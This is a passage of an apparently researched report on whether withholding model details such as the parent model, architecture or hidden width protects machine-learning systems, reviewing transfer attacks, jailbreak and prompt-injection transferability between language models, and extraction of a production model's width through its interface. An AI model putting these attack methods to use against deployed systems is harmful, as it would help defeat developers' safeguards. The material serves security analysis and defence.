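| 102 types of flower | ResNet50 | None | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack did much better when the developer had retrained only the last layer. The untargeted result for irises is weak evidence about the parent, because the iris model was so sensitive to noise that almost any change to its input changed its output. The tasks also differ in more than the number of frozen layers, so the table alone can't show that retraining more layers protects a model.

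A further test suggests that the size of the change matters more than the number of layers retrained. Wang and colleagues followed a tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to build a classifier that tells ants from bees. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when they retrained only the last layer and 87.4% when they retrained every layer. They attribute this to the short, gentle training in the tutorial, which barely moved the weights. (With only two classes, a targeted attack just has to change the answer, so these rates aren't comparable with the targeted ones in the table.)

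Developers can't always retrain a model more thoroughly. When the face data was cut from 90 pictures per person to 50 and two fewer layers were frozen, accuracy fell to 19.1%, while a model with only the last layer retrained still reached 97.69%. A developer with little data may therefore have to keep the model close to its parent, where this attack works best.

The attacker also has to target the right layer of the parent. When Wang and colleagues ran a standard white-box attack against the parent's own answers and tried the resulting images on the fine-tuned models, fewer than 0.3% worked. The parent's answers come from its last layer, which the developer had replaced. Success also depended on which inner layer the attacker chose. Against the face model, targeted success fell from 92.6% at layer 15 to 1.2% or less at layer 10 and below.

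Later attacks needed less information. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing the target's labels, and reports that it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by over 40%. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* assumes that the attacker knows only the public pretrained model.

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) and *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) vary what the attacker knows about a fine-tuned image classifier. In the second work, an attack that used only the pretrained part of the network came close to white-box results. It beat both a strong attack with a large query budget and almost all attacks built on surrogates that matched the target in other details. This held for each way of fine-tuning tested, which seems to conflict with the flower result. The conflict may be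 smaller than it seems, because retraining every layer can change a model a great deal or, as with the ants and bees, hardly at all.

### Finding out a parent that the developer hasn't named

Wang and colleagues also tried to identify the parents of seven fine-tuned models, each with a different public parent. For each candidate parent, they made images that caused its last copied layer to output only zeros. If the target came from that parent, its answer no longer depended on the image, and it gave all the labels nearly equal scores.

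On a scale from 0 to 1, the inequality of the scores was at most 0.058 when the candidate was the true parent and at least 0.443 when it wasn't. The method picked the right parent for all seven models and could tell apart two releases of Google's InceptionV3, which share an architecture but have different weights. It used ten images per candidate, so checking seven candidates takes 70 queries.

The method works only when the developer has retrained just the last layer. It failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, but those were also harder to attack through the parent, so an attacker can take a failed test as a sign to look for an easier target. The method also needs the scores for all the labels, so a service that returns only its top label would block it in this form, which is another reason to follow the NCSC's advice on limiting outputs. Even then, an attacker with seven attempts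 could prepare one image on each candidate parent and submit them all.

If a target stays close to the model it was built from, disclosing that model may therefore help an attacker a lot when they have only one attempt, but hardly at all when they can send a hundred queries and read the scores.

### Making the parent less useful

Developers can also try to make knowledge of the parent less useful to attackers. Wang and colleagues tested two defences. One deletes random pixels from each image before classifying it, repeats this three times and takes the majority answer. The other retrains the target so that its inner layers produce different numbers from the parent's, while keeping its answers accurate.

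| Task and defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, no defence | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces, about 40% of pixels deleted | 91.4% | 30.3% | 92.47% |
| Faces, retrained away from the parent | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |
| Irises, no defence | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Irises, 2% of pixels deleted | 51.93% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Irises, retrained away from the parent | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.83% |

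Retraining worked better overall. It lowered the face model's accuracy by about three points and even improved the iris model. It also meant the identification test could no longer be used to identify the parent model. But training the face model took about two hours instead of a few minutes.

Both defences made it much harder to impersonate a chosen person, but an attacker who only wanted to avoid being recognised would still have succeeded more than nine times in ten. Attackers may also be able to get around the pixel defence by allowing for deleted pixels when they prepare the image. Wang and colleagues saw no clear way around the retraining, but they didn't test it against an attack designed for it. They also proposed combining several models with different parents, but left that for later work.

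### Similarity between language models

With language models, researchers mostly study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (now titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent ordinary text in similar ways.

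A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its representation, which changes from layer to layer. Two models' lists can't be compared directly because they may have different lengths, and even lists of equal length needn't use the same position for the same thing. Angell and colleagues therefore compared which prompts each model places close together. They gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts, took the representations from a layer about four-fifths of the way through each model, and linked every prompt to its 100 nearest neighbours. If *G* and *G′* are the two sets of links, the similarity is

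$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

This is the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has.

As a small example, take four prompts and link each to its single nearest neighbour.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe for bread | A recipe for cake | A recipe for cake |
| A recipe for cake | A recipe for bread | A recipe for bread |
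| A poem for a birthday | A poem about the sea | A recipe for cake |
| A poem about the sea | A poem for a birthday | A poem for a birthday |

The two models share three links, and each has one that the other lacks. That makes five distinct links, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. In the real data, Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5. At 0.5, two models share on average about 67 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, compared with about one if the neighbours were random.

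One study compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 10,329 prompts that combined 33 kinds of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another language model scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The study measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by its average score, and counted it as a success on the target if the best of the target's ten answers scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

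They measure transfer with AUROC, the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed there. A value of 0.5 means that results on the source predict success on the target no better than chance, and 1 means that they rank every successful prompt above every failed one. If the value is high, an attacker can use the source to choose which prompts to try first, but not to estimate how many will work. Katzir and Elovici found this kind of prediction very unreliable for individual images.

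No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so low similarity doesn't guarantee safety. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, though there were only six of them. Angell and colleagues report 380 pairs because they count each pair in both directions. Similarity and averaged transfer are the same in either direction, so there are 190 separate comparisons, 15 of them between the larger models.

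This correlation could have other causes, so the researchers also changed the similarity deliberately. Training a surrogate on the target's answers to harmless requests made the two models more similar and increased the transfer of jailbreaks. They tested only three pairs of models, but the result suggests that an attacker may be able to make a surrogate more similar to a target without knowing which model the target was built from. The same training barely changed the similarity between models from the same family, which were already much alike.

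Angell and colleagues didn't compare an attacker who knows the parent with one who doesn't. Two other papers address parentage more directly. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks transferred best to fine-tuned language models when they were prepared on the targets' own parent. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between similarity and transfer among models that share a base architecture or pretraining history. That figure comes from 26 pairs and excludes some models that fitted the pattern badly. Transfer also depended on direction. Attacks passed from Mistral to NeuralChat, which was fine-tuned from it, far more often than the other way.

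### Where a shared parent isn't enough

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are built from two pretrained models, an image network and a language model, joined by a small connecting network. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 of these. They looked for images that would make a model comply with harmful requests, and always found one that worked on the model they prepared it on. The images had almost no effect on other models, even those built from the same image network or the same language model. Preparing an image on eight models at once didn't help.

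They then tried models that were much more alike. Four started with identical weights in every part, including the connector, and differed only in how much extra training data they received. An image prepared on one partly worked on the other three. On a score for harmful and useful answers, it raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was made on.

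Schaeffer and colleagues found that an attack image worked poorly even on later versions of the model it was made on. They prepared the image on a model that had been through its training data once, then tried it on the same model after further training. By the third pass, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without any attack. A developer who keeps training a model after publishing details of an early version may therefore make those details less useful.

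Attacks transferred strongly only when the researchers used eight close relatives of the target together. An outsider who knows the names of the components would rarely have eight such models, but could train some with enough computing power. Even those eight didn't produce an image that worked on a model whose connector the researchers had trained in a separate first stage, so a seemingly minor training choice can matter more than knowing which two models the target was built from.

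Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that such attacks are impossible. They lacked the resources to try more sophisticated methods, and they had no exact definition of the "highly similar" models that made transfer work. Their result also dates from 2024 and concerns images, which give an attacker far more freedom than a short text. They suspect that this freedom lets an attack depend on a quirk of one model.

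### Open-weight models and their closed relatives

Several companies publish the weights of some language models and sell access to others. OpenAI released gpt-oss alongside its closed GPT models, and Google publishes Gemma while keeping Gemini closed. If the open models resemble the closed ones, attackers could use them as surrogates.

How closely a closed model resembles an open one depends on how the two are related. The closed model might have been fine-tuned from the open one, its parent. The developer might instead have trained one on the other's answers, or trained both on much the same data. Two models from one company may also share little beyond some engineering methods. Outsiders usually can't tell which applies.

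A fair test would compare attacks on the same closed model using two surrogates of similar ability, one from the target's developer and one from another developer. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run this test. The closest is *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026), which found that open models chosen for their likely resemblance to particular closed models, such as Gemma 3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, were better surrogates than randomly matched ones. Some of the chosen pairs came from different developers, so the advantage can't be attributed to a shared developer.

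Other recent results are mixed. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports high transfer from gpt-oss to two closed OpenAI models and one from Google, but it used no other surrogate against them for comparison. *JailBound* (2026) prepared attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model, and a substantial minority worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, so an attacker may not need a model related to the target. The paper says its results don't establish that family resemblance plays a causal role, and it doesn't separate the models' own resistance from any safeguards around them.

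*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found a much larger difference between model families with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Injections prepared on a small Qwen model often worked on a larger Qwen model but almost never on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two closed models may have been harder to fool regardless of family, since the study didn't test them with injections prepared on related models.

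Attacks can transfer poorly even between models that share a developer and a product name. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) prepared attacks on each of four generations of Google's Gemma and tried them on the others. Between 12.3% and 33.7% succeeded on the generation they were made for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded on another. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that releasing an open model exposes its closed ones. It also shouldn't rule this out, because a closed model could be more similar to an open one of the same date than two Gemma generations are to each other. The developer has both models, so it can test whether attacks transfer between them before releasing the open one.

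### Compared with architecture and data

For image classifiers, knowing the parent can help an attacker more than knowing the architecture or having the training data, if fine-tuning has changed the parent little. Knowing the architecture added a few percentage points among common convolutional networks, and having the dataset added 4 to 11 points for an attacker who had already collected a substitute. Larger gains from knowing the architecture, such as those for the BiT models, may partly reflect a shared parent. Knowing the parent, Wang and colleagues made the face model misidentify faces as a chosen person 92.6% of the time. An attack that pushed each face towards a random wrong person would hit the chosen one less than 2% of the time. Knowing the parent could have added less than that difference, because they didn't test how well a skilled attacker could do with the wrong parent.

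These results support the NCSC's choice of the parent model as its main example, and also the more cautious wording of its 2024 edition. The parent's name is less useful to an attacker if the target was heavily fine-tuned, and can be easy to discover if the fine-tuning was light. Withholding the name protects most when the target stays close to its parent and outsiders learn little from querying it, as with a door camera that reveals only whether the lock opens. There is good evidence that related language models share weaknesses, but nobody seems to have measured how much an attacker gains from being told the parent's name.

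## What attackers achieve when the details are withheld

The third premise is that an attacker who isn't told a detail will get neither the detail nor an equally good attack. But the attacker can get around a missing detail by sending the target queries, working out the detail from the target's behaviour, using many different surrogates at once, or guessing. The better these methods work, the less a developer gains by withholding the detail.

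### Copying the target by querying it

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) gave the classic demonstration in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier automatically and never revealed its design. They then attacked the classifier using 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad and the labels the service returned.

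A hundred digits are too few to train a good surrogate, so they let the surrogate choose what to ask next. After each round of training, they made a new image from every image they had:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x))$$

Here *O*(*x*) is the target's label for *x*, *F* with the subscript *O*(*x*) is the surrogate's score for that label, and λ is the step size. The new images lie where the surrogate's output changes fastest, so the target's labels for them help the surrogate learn the target's boundaries. The collection doubles each round and reaches 6,400 images after six rounds.

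The finished surrogate labelled only 67% of real test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on it fooled the target. That rate was 84.24% when the attackers started from 150 MNIST digits instead of their own drawings. The attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, which is a lot, although people could still read the digits.

They repeated the attack, using two types of surrogate, on classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained for them. The table shows how often each classifier was wrong.

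| Surrogate | Amazon, 800 queries | Amazon, 6,400 queries | Google, 800 queries | Google, 6,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 87.44% | 96.78% | 84.50% | 97.17% |
| Logistic regression | 96.19% | 96.43% | 88.94% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression. An attacker who read this and switched from a neural network to logistic regression would have gained about nine percentage points at 800 queries and nothing at 6,400. Even the nine points may overstate the documentation's value, because logistic regression also did better against Google at 800 queries, and Papernot and colleagues never found out what model Google used. An attacker who always started with logistic regression would have learned nothing useful from Amazon's documentation.

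Papernot and colleagues found a larger benefit from matching the architecture when they tested a target of their own. Adversarial examples made with a surrogate that had the target's exact architecture fooled the target 75.74% of the time, compared with 43.48% to 65.95% for eight other surrogates. The gap of about ten points over the best alternative is larger than most of the gains measured between common convolutional networks, though they describe the effect of architecture as limited.

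*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other kinds of classifier and cut the number of queries. However, handwritten digits are about the easiest case. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) report that copying a target this way fails on complex image tasks. Newer methods do better, but one used at least four million queries against classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which an operator might well notice even if 800 would be overlooked.

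### Searching on the target itself

Other attacks skip the copy and use queries to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. If *f*(*x*) is the score that the target gives to some label, the attacker can nudge a single pixel value up and down by a small amount δ and compare the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + \delta e_i) - f(x - \delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

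The symbol *eᵢ* means that only the *i*-th value changes. Estimating the gradient takes two queries per value, so a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, takes 6,144 queries. An early attack of this type needed more than two million queries per image on ImageNet. Later attacks change many values at once in random directions, which gives a rougher estimate with far fewer queries.

An attacker who searches this way needs to know nothing about the architecture or the training data. A surrogate can still reduce the number of queries needed, and Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) measured by how much in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. They first prepared an adversarial example on a few surrogates and tried it on the target. If it failed, they started a query search from that example instead of from the original image.

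The table shows the average number of queries per successful adversarial example, using whichever of two search methods needed fewer queries when combined with surrogates. Attacks on ordinary target models were targeted at the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability, while attacks on robust target models were untargeted.

| Target | Worked at the first try | Queries without surrogates | Queries with surrogates |
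|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 10.1% | 2,632 | 2,532 |
| MNIST, robust | 3.1% | 50,102 | 49,776 |

On the two easy datasets, using surrogate models cut the number of queries by more than three quarters. Some of the saving came from adversarial examples that worked immediately, and some came from starting the search from the ones that failed. On CIFAR-10, the search needed 781 queries per success when it started from a failed transfer attack, compared with 2,143 when it started from the original images.

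The attacker made these savings with surrogates that did not match the target's architecture. The CIFAR-10 target was a DenseNet, and the surrogates were three small networks of a much older and simpler design. However, the surrogates were built for the same task with the same labels, and the target returned a score for every label.

Success did depend on whether the target had been trained to be robust. Replacing the ordinary surrogates with two adversarially trained ones raised first-try success against the robust CIFAR-10 target from 10.1% to 40.7%, but lowered it against the ordinary target from 63.6% to 18.4%. No combination of the five surrogates worked well against both. Awad and colleagues, by contrast, found robust surrogates better against either kind of target, which may be because their models were only mildly robust. Knowing how the developer trained a strongly robust target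 would therefore help an attacker, but the attacker could probably find out by sending a few images made with each kind of surrogate.

Suya and colleagues also considered an attacker who doesn't mind which images the attack works on. On ImageNet, an attacker who wanted any 10 adversarial examples from a pool of 100 images could use over 70% fewer queries by attacking the most promising images first. A spammer is in roughly this position, and needs less help from disclosure than an attacker who has to alter one specific image.

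The amount of information in the target's answers matters more than any of this. In the *SoK* survey, the best attack with access to only the top label succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to all the scores succeeded almost every time. With full scores and four surrogates, the average number of queries in another of its tests fell from 2,317 to 117.

### Reading the design from the interface

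Hidden details can also leak. Oh and colleagues inferred an image network's family from its answers, Maia and colleagues recovered a network's layers using signals from a power cable, and Wang and colleagues identified the parent models from which other models were built. Companies that sell access to language models face the same problem, even though OpenAI and Google declined to publish the architectures of GPT-4 and PaLM-2.

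Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one of those hidden numbers from several OpenAI models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, then multiplies this list, **h**, by a large table of weights **W** to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

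$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$$

The length *h* is the model's width, or hidden dimension, and is closely related to its overall size. A vocabulary might contain 100,000 tokens, but the scores can't vary in 100,000 independent ways because they are all computed from the same *h* numbers.

Suppose the width is 2 and the vocabulary has five tokens. Every list of five scores is then a weighted sum of the same two columns of **W**. An outsider who collects two lists, neither of which is a multiple of the other, can write any third list as a weighted sum of them. With a real model, the outsider collects lists until every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is the width.

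OpenAI's interface returned only the probabilities of the top five tokens, but it let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the full list of scores by pushing different tokens into the top five. They found the widths of two older models, ada and babbage, for $1 and $2, and those of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were right and asked them not to publish the ones for gpt-3.5-turbo.

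*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), published the same month, independently estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width for under $1,000. The measurements suggested a width of at most 4,600 to 4,650, and the team guessed 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two. Carlini and colleagues' published results neither confirm nor refute this estimate, and the two teams tested different versions of the model. But OpenAI's request had not stopped others from looking for the number.

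Both companies changed their interfaces in response. Most providers now reveal only the probability of the token the model produced, and no longer offer logit bias. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what attackers can still learn. They sent strange mixtures of characters that make a model's next token hard to predict, and repeated each prompt until the same large set of tokens had appeared in the responses to every prompt. This gave them a complete table of probabilities to analyse. They estimated the model's number of layers and total size from how long it took to produce its first token.

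On 32 open models with known widths, the width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models with at least three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, a rough answer would cost more than $200,000, while the earlier attack gave an exact one for $200. Attackers can still extract some information despite the restrictions, but doing so is now slow, expensive and easy to notice.

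The width probably isn't worth even $200 to someone planning a transfer attack, because it doesn't tell them which way the target's gradients point, and they can't train a similar model from one number. Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of some models and saw no immediate practical consequences. They suggest the layer might improve other attacks, but didn't test this. The interface results show that a company can't count on keeping its architecture secret, but provide little evidence of how useful the secret is to an attacker.

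The restrictions also limit legitimate uses. Finlayson and colleagues proposed using the same analysis to detect when a provider has changed its model and to catch companies that resell an open model against its licence. They tested the first idea only on saved versions of open models. They think these uses outweigh the harm and would prefer providers to keep the access available. Logit bias also had other uses, such as blocking unwanted words.

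### Many surrogates in place of the right one

An attacker who can't tell which surrogate is right can use several. They look for a single altered image *x′* that raises the combined loss of all *m* surrogates:

$$\max_{x'} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon$$

A change that fools several different networks is less likely to rely on a quirk of one of them, so it has a better chance against a network the attacker has never seen. For targeted attacks, the best single surrogate that Suya and colleagues tried succeeded 53% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 35% on MNIST. Combining surrogates raised these rates to more than 63% and 60%. On ImageNet, it raised the rate from 0.2% to 3.4%, so the attack still failed almost every time. Jalwana and colleagues saw a similar benefit from using three surrogates instead of one, with data they had collected themselves.

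Running an attack for longer also helps. Researchers usually stop after a fixed number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones. The *SoK* survey ran 11 attacks for longer against a DenseNet, and one attack's targeted success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. It still took less time than a more elaborate attack stopped at 40 steps. An attacker can't easily tell when to stop, because the attack fools all the surrogates almost at once while its success on the target keeps rising. But running longer requires no information about the target, and no study of disclosure has reported a gain from a single detail as large as this one of about 60 percentage points.

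Altered images have also fooled commercial models whose design is secret. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. It also includes tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Gemini 2.0 model. Models that reason at length before they answer were no harder to fool than their ordinary counterparts, and some were easier. The paper suggests that this is because the reasoning models reason only in text and process images with much the same component as the ordinary ones. If so, an attacker needs a good surrogate only for that component.

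A year earlier, *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) had less success with images prepared on one open model, MiniGPT-4, to make a target's answers positive, negative or neutral in tone. The images worked on several open models of other sizes and designs, but least well on GPT-4o. On that model, the positive images lowered the share of positive answers from 28% to 23%, and the negative images raised the share of negative answers from 5% to 6%. Only the neutral images had a clear effect, raising the share of neutral answers from 67% to 83%.

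The two studies had different goals and methods, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the choice of surrogates. Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find images that reliably make other models comply with harmful requests, which is further evidence that an attack's success depends on its goal. All the commercial models in these tests have since been replaced, and their successors may be easier or harder to fool. But the 2025 result shows that keeping the architecture secret wasn't enough to protect the leading models of that time.

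### Good guesses and convenient assumptions

Attackers can sometimes guess the details a developer withholds. Papernot and colleagues point out that anyone attacking an image classifier knows at least that it takes images and returns labels, and can choose a convolutional network on that basis. Today, they might also try a transformer. Attackers can guess the parent model too. If six in ten companies in some field fine-tune the same public model, an attacker who guesses it every time will be right six times in ten. Keeping the parent model secret therefore protects a developer more when the parent is an unusual choice.

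How well an attacker does after guessing the withheld details is harder to judge, because experiments often give the attacker help that a real one wouldn't have. The *SoK* survey sorts attacks by whether the attacker can send queries, what the target returns, and how much suitable data the attacker starts with. This makes it easier to tell realistic assumptions from those made for convenience.

| Matter | Convenient assumption | More realistic assumption | Effect of the convenient one |
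|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The surrogate's data comes from the same source as the target's | Plenty of similar data, with little or partial overlap | Makes attackers look stronger |
| Output | The target returns a score for every label | It returns the top few scores or only a label | Makes attackers look stronger |
| Running time | The attack stops after a fixed number of steps | The attacker continues for as long as it helps | Makes attackers look weaker |

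According to the survey, attacks on real commercial interfaces most resemble the case where the attacker's data has no overlap with the target's training data. The survey found no attacks designed for someone with plenty of data that overlaps partly or not at all with the target's, even though many real attackers would be in that position. Only one attack in the survey was designed for a target that returns its top few scores, as many commercial services do. The survey's researchers wrote a better one, but it mostly did worse than an existing attack that uses only the label. This suggests that attackers haven't yet learned to use such scores well, and that today's figures may understate what they could do with them.

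The argument for secrecy depends on how often uninformed attackers succeed, but that rate is poorly known for the most realistic cases. The success of supposedly uninformed attackers doesn't show that secrecy is useless if they already had the target's training data.

### Two recorded cases

Two cases in MITRE's catalogue show how attackers cope without inside information. In one, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks evaded a detector of botnet domains, the web addresses that malicious software generates automatically to contact its operators. Starting from published research and a detection model that anyone could download, they developed a general way to alter the addresses so that the detector no longer recognised them.

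The other case concerns Proofpoint's email filter, which put its scores in the headers of messages that passed through it. Researchers sent many emails, collected the scores and trained a copy of the filter on them. They studied the copy to learn what raised or lowered a score, then used this to write messages that got past the real filter.

Even if a vendor of botnet detectors had kept its own design secret, the papers and the public model would still have been online. If its detector resembled the public one, attackers already had most of what they needed. Proofpoint controlled the crucial information, but that information was in the product's output rather than in a publication. The NCSC cites the Proofpoint case in its advice on limiting what attackers know, and the case supports the advice on outputs much better than the advice on publishing. Neither case had a comparison group, so we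 can't tell how the same researchers would have done with more or less information.

### Putting a number on secrecy

These ways around a missing detail can be combined into one estimate. Let *s*₁ be the attack success rate with the detail and *s*₀ the rate without it, so that *s*₁ − *s*₀ is the gain from disclosure. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker learns the detail anyway, by inference, leak or guess. If the developer publishes the detail, the attacker succeeds at rate *s*₁. If the developer withholds it, the attacker's expected success rate is

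$$q s_1 + (1-q) s_0$$

Subtracting this from *s*₁ gives the protection from secrecy:

$$P = (1-q)(s_1 - s_0)$$

Suppose an attacker succeeds 70% of the time with the detail and 50% without it, and has a 60% chance of learning it even if the developer withholds it. Then *P* = 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Withholding the detail lowers the attacker's success rate from 70% to 62%, a drop of 8 points, compared with the 20-point difference between knowing the detail and not knowing it. If the chance of learning the detail rises to 90%, the drop is only 2 points.

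Oh and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of the formula. Knowing the family added 4.0 points, and their method identified it 90.4% of the time after 100 queries. The formula therefore predicts that withholding the family gives about 0.4 points of protection (9.6% of 4.0), and they measured 0.5.

Both inputs change over time, since a detail that is hard to learn now may leak later, which raises *q*, and better attacks for uninformed attackers raise *s*₀. *q* also depends on who is attacking, because a government could pay for 200 billion tokens and a student could not. The formula assumes that an attacker who fails to learn the detail falls back on the best uninformed attack. An attacker who commits to a wrong guess may do worse than that, in which case secrecy protects more than the formula implies.

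The formula covers a single attempt, but many attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *s* and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries works is

$$1 - (1-s)^n$$

The table compares an attacker who has a 20% chance of success on each try with one who lacks the detail and has a 10% chance.

| Number of tries | With the detail | Without the detail | Difference |
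|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Withholding the details lowers an attacker's chance of success more over ten tries than over one, but an attacker without them still succeeds about two times in three. Over thirty tries, withholding them makes almost no difference.

Real tries aren't independent, however. Ten images made on the same surrogate may all fail because that surrogate responds differently from the target. In the extreme case, a 20% success rate could mean that every attempt succeeds against one target in five and none succeeds against the rest, so ten tries are no better than one. Attackers can reduce this problem by switching surrogates between tries. They can also learn from each failure, as in the hybrid attacks, and repeated tries may then work better than the formula predicts. The operator can also block the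 account after the third suspicious image.

### Where secrecy raises the cost

Withholding details protects a model most when the attacker gets few tries and little feedback. Someone who writes malicious software for a victim's computer may have no way to test it against the victim's detector first. They can't copy the detector or use its responses to search for a way past it, so they have to rely on surrogate models and guesses. A closer surrogate helps this attacker more than it helps someone with an account on a public service and a thousand free queries.

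Operators can put more attackers in that position by limiting queries and watching for unusual ones, but Papernot and colleagues note that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. Carlini and colleagues add that catching these attackers requires the provider to keep a shared record of all users' queries, which creates a privacy risk. They also note that attackers have often defeated systems that detect malicious queries. A limit can still help if it forces an attacker to open a hundred accounts.

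A developer who wants to keep a detail secret also has to check both what it publishes and what its interface reveals. The changes OpenAI and Google made in 2024 to limit output protect a model's width only as long as nobody publishes it, since one line in a technical report would disclose what now takes 200 billion tokens to estimate. Before those changes, leaving the architecture out of the report achieved little, because an attacker could obtain the width through the interface for $200.

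## What security engineering has learned about secrecy

Cryptographers usually plan for leaked designs by following Kerckhoffs's principle, published in 1883, which requires a cipher to stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle doesn't ban secrecy altogether, though people often cite it as if it did. How far it applies to machine learning depends on whether a model has anything that can serve as a key.

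### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant hiding the material parts of the system, such as tables, codebooks and machines. The key, a short piece of information that the sender and receiver agree on, stays secret. The third requirement is that they must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

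Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. If hundreds of officers carry the same codebook, the enemy may capture a copy in any battle, even if every officer is loyal. An army that depends on a secret codebook therefore has to restrict it to a few top commanders. Kerckhoffs rejected an Austrian colonel's improved grille (a plate with holes for scrambling the letters of a message) because it required secrecy, even though it seemed undecipherable to him.

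Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should consider everything else public knowledge. The principle doesn't require them to publish the design. An engineer who builds a cipher to withstand an enemy who has the plans, and then locks the plans in a safe, has followed it. Kerckhoffs did want more openness than this, but his argument that openness helps defenders is separate from the principle. He urged the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly, partly because officers who had studied codebreaking would make fewer mistakes with their keys.

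In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon turned the principle into the mathematical assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". The enemy knows every way the system can encipher a message and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system. One of his two answers was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since designers must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

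His other answer was that uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker doesn't know which of three types of cipher the sender used, one can treat the three as a single larger system whose key includes the choice of type.

### Why a key is a better secret than a design

Shannon's trick makes it possible to compare the two kinds of secret. If an attacker considers *n* possibilities equally likely, the secret is worth as much as a key of

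$$b = \log_2 n$$

bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities the attacker has to try.

| Secret | Possibilities | Equivalent key length |
|---|---|---|
| Which of Shannon's three types of cipher the sender used | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Which of five families an image classifier belongs to | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| The key of a MIFARE Classic smart card | 281 trillion | 48 bits |
| A common modern key | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 bits |

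There are many more possible full architectures than families, so a full architecture would be worth more bits, but an attacker doesn't need all of them. In Oh and colleagues' experiment with five families, an attacker who didn't know the right one did only about four percentage points worse. With a good cipher, by contrast, someone who has the wrong key learns nothing.

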